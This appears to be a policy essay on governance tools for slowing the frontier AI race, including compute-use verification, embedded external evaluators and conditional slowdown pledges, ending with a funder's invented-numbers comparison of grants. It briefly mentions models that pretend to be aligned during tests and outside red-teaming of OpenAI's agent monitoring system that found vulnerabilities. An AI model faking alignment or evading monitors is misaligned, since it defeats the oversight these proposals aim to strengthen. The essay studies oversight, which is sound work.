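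Supporters of open-weight models have a more basic objection. Willison quotes an August 2026 letter arguing that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" that outsiders can't inspect. This is a good reason to let outsiders examine closed models, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, because a developer can't take back published weights.

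### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. One version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might improve AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances.

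The signatories wanted society to have the option to buy time, which it currently lacks, but they didn't ask for a pause. The option is valuable because society can wait for better information before deciding whether to use it. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can support the tools as insurance, and someone who wants to slow down now needs them anyway. The comments under the letter show this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that we must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote only of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Schulman also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

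Tools for slowing down AI development are worth very little if nobody is willing to use them. Officials in Washington might leave them unused if they can't say how large a lead would let them slow down. Companies might also race faster because they believe they can slow down later, or tell critics to wait until the tools are finished. Funders can reduce these dangers by asking governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them use the tools.

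### How far verification tools have come

To verify a slowdown, inspectors mainly need to know what a developer is doing with its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips requires such audited reports. For example, a company that had promised not to use a new model for research could break that promise on unmonitored chips.

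Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reports would work:

1. The company logs each job on its chips, including the hours used, the kind of work, the user, the model and the data.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. It sorts the jobs into research on capabilities and everything else.
4. It publishes the totals.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, while one that is pacing uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. Companies could cheat at several of these steps, such as by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company that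 reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. It would be worth testing the 6% figure on a company with permission to cheat before anyone relies on it.

An agreement between countries needs much more verification, because a government has more money and more places to hide chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of checks. It finds that researchers have suggested many methods but have seldom worked out how to put them into practice or combine them without creating new weak points.

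Limits on research are harder to check than limits on large training runs, because people can keep ideas in their heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews, and sting operations. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors would know roughly where to look. As AI systems take over the research, inspectors could shift some of their attention from people to chips.

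Another group of researchers wants to build the limit into the chips. Under their "hardwired pause", countries would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that the pause could last a decade or more, because anyone who cheated would need hundreds of thousands of older chips for months or years, and only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Two of those members, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips could be built to run only models that inspectors had approved. The plan would slow everyone, but the United States and China would have to agree to it first, and better training methods would gradually reduce the number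 of chips needed to cheat.

None of this is ready for a treaty. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on verification technology as a small group. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. David isn't an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but Dean and Larsen's doubts about their own basic method also suggest that the tools aren't ready.

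Verification by itself hardly affects who builds transformative AI first, and it leads to more precautions only if someone agrees to a limit. It can fail by leaking secrets to rivals, or by missing a hidden project while making everyone else feel safe.

### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators can help even without an agreement, because a company may be more careful when outsiders can see what it does. They cost the company some staff time, so their effect on who wins should be small. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives Anthropic's four requirements for a good evaluator:

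- It has enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to be aligned.
- It doesn't depend on the company for money or for running its work.
- It can see how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work.
- It can publish what it finds without prior restrictions.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting them. In October, six METR researchers received laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, but it can't stop them from publishing. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to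 publish.

The companies didn't offer this freedom at once. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both had promised them editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions. The companies have some legitimate reason for concern, because information that helps someone judge a model's danger may also be a trade secret.

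OpenAI's evaluators have less access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

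Financial ties to the companies they assess also threaten evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Its suggested contribution is about $10 million to $50 million for a top company, or roughly 0.05% of capital spending. A philanthropist could start such a fund without waiting for a law, although the companies would still have to give its evaluators access.

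There is some evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI fixes them, the exercise will have achieved a lot for a few weeks' work.

### Promises to slow down if others do

A careful developer can promise to take more precautions if its rivals do the same. This protects its lead, because it doesn't have to act until they join, and if they do, everyone takes more precautions. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* points out that the companies' proposals for a slowdown in September all depended on others taking part.

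Conditional promises to slow down can easily have no effect. If each of three companies promises to slow down once the other two have slowed, all three can wait forever. They should instead promise to start slowing down on the same day, once all of them have signed. The number of signatures required also matters. If five companies are each 80% likely to sign and decide independently, the chance that all five sign is 33%, but the chance that at least four sign is 74%. A rule that needs only four is much more likely to take effect, though the fifth company would be free to race.

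Conditional promises can also weaken safety. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every company had a rule like this, one careless company could lead the rest to lower their precautions. Before giving credit for a conditional promise, a funder or an official should check that the condition is specific, that outsiders can tell when it has been met, and that it could plausibly be met soon.

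### Sharing the gains

Developers race partly because the loser gets so little. To make losing less bad, companies could promise in advance to share part of any enormous profits, and countries could promise each other access to the medicine and energy that AI makes possible. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its precautions from 0.25 to 0.40 if its rival's enmity (how much the rival minds losing) falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

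Sharing can also make it matter less to everyone else who wins. If sharing raised vR from 0.7 to 0.8 in the earlier sum, the total would rise by 0.036, almost as much as if C's chance of winning rose by 10 points. Ordinary people could have a lot at stake. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss Plan A, a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to slow AI down and spread its power widely. Even in that slower future, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, so most people would depend on how others shared the gains.

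The obvious weakness is that a winner may be powerful enough to break its promise. Money also can't compensate a government that fears conquest, and sharing the technology itself could help a follower catch up. Two companies could make the promise more credible by holding shares in each other before either wins, although competition authorities might object. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions benefit sharing as a possible part of a treaty but focuses on verification. Designing a promise that would hold after one side wins seems a good project for a funder.

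### A funder compares three grants

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three grants. The numbers are invented, but they use the same starting point as before, with an expected value of 0.572:

- Support for C raises q by half a point. Rivals notice, and both developers' safety chances fall by a tenth of a point.
- A campaign for C to slow down alone has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, sC rises by 5 points and q falls by 3.
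- Verification work raises the chance of a joint slowdown by 5 points. A joint slowdown adds 5 points to both safety chances and lowers q by 2.

The table shows how much each grant adds to the expected value, in thousandths, depending on how good R's future would be.

| Grant | R's win is as bad as a disaster (vR = 0) | Earlier example (vR = 0.7) | R's win is as good as C's (vR = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
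| Support for C | 3.60 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Campaign for C to slow down | −0.55 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Verification work | 0.15 | 1.66 | 2.30 |

Only verification does some good in every column, but if R's future would be terrible, supporting C does 24 times as much good. A funder who has good reason to be confident that R's future would be terrible should therefore support C, even though verification is the safer choice across views. The two grants do equal good when vR is about 0.6.

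Other estimates can also reverse the ranking. In the middle column:

- If rivals didn't react to the support for C at all, it would be worth 1.90 and would come first. If both developers' safety fell by more than about 0.23 points, it would do harm.
- If C's slowdown lowered its chance of winning by only 1 point, perhaps because R depends on copying C, the campaign would be worth 1.57, almost as much as verification. If the slowdown lowered that chance by 5 points, the campaign would do harm by succeeding.
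- If verification work raised the chance of a joint slowdown by less than about 3.3 points, supporting C would be better.

The last figure deserves the most scrutiny. The 5 points might come from a 25% chance that leaders want a joint slowdown and a 20% chance that, if they do, it happens only because of the new tools. If the chance that leaders want one is only 10%, the work adds 2 points and comes last, at 0.66. The funder might then do better to pay for efforts to persuade governments, since having the tools won't make leaders want to use them.

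A $20 million grant is almost nothing to a company that can raise $65 billion in one round, so half a point of q is far too generous an estimate of its effect. The same grant could pay for many engineers in a field as small as verification, although the first few million dollars would probably do more good than the last.

Verification tools may also arrive too late. If they have only a 50% chance of being ready when leaders need them, verification is worth 0.83 in the middle column, less than supporting C. The tools need about a 65% chance of being ready on time for verification to stay ahead. According to 80,000 Hours, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human help as early as 2027, which would leave very little time to design and install new chips. A funder who finds that plausible should favour measures that could work within months, such as auditing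 the records companies already keep and training the inspectors a treaty would need from its first day.
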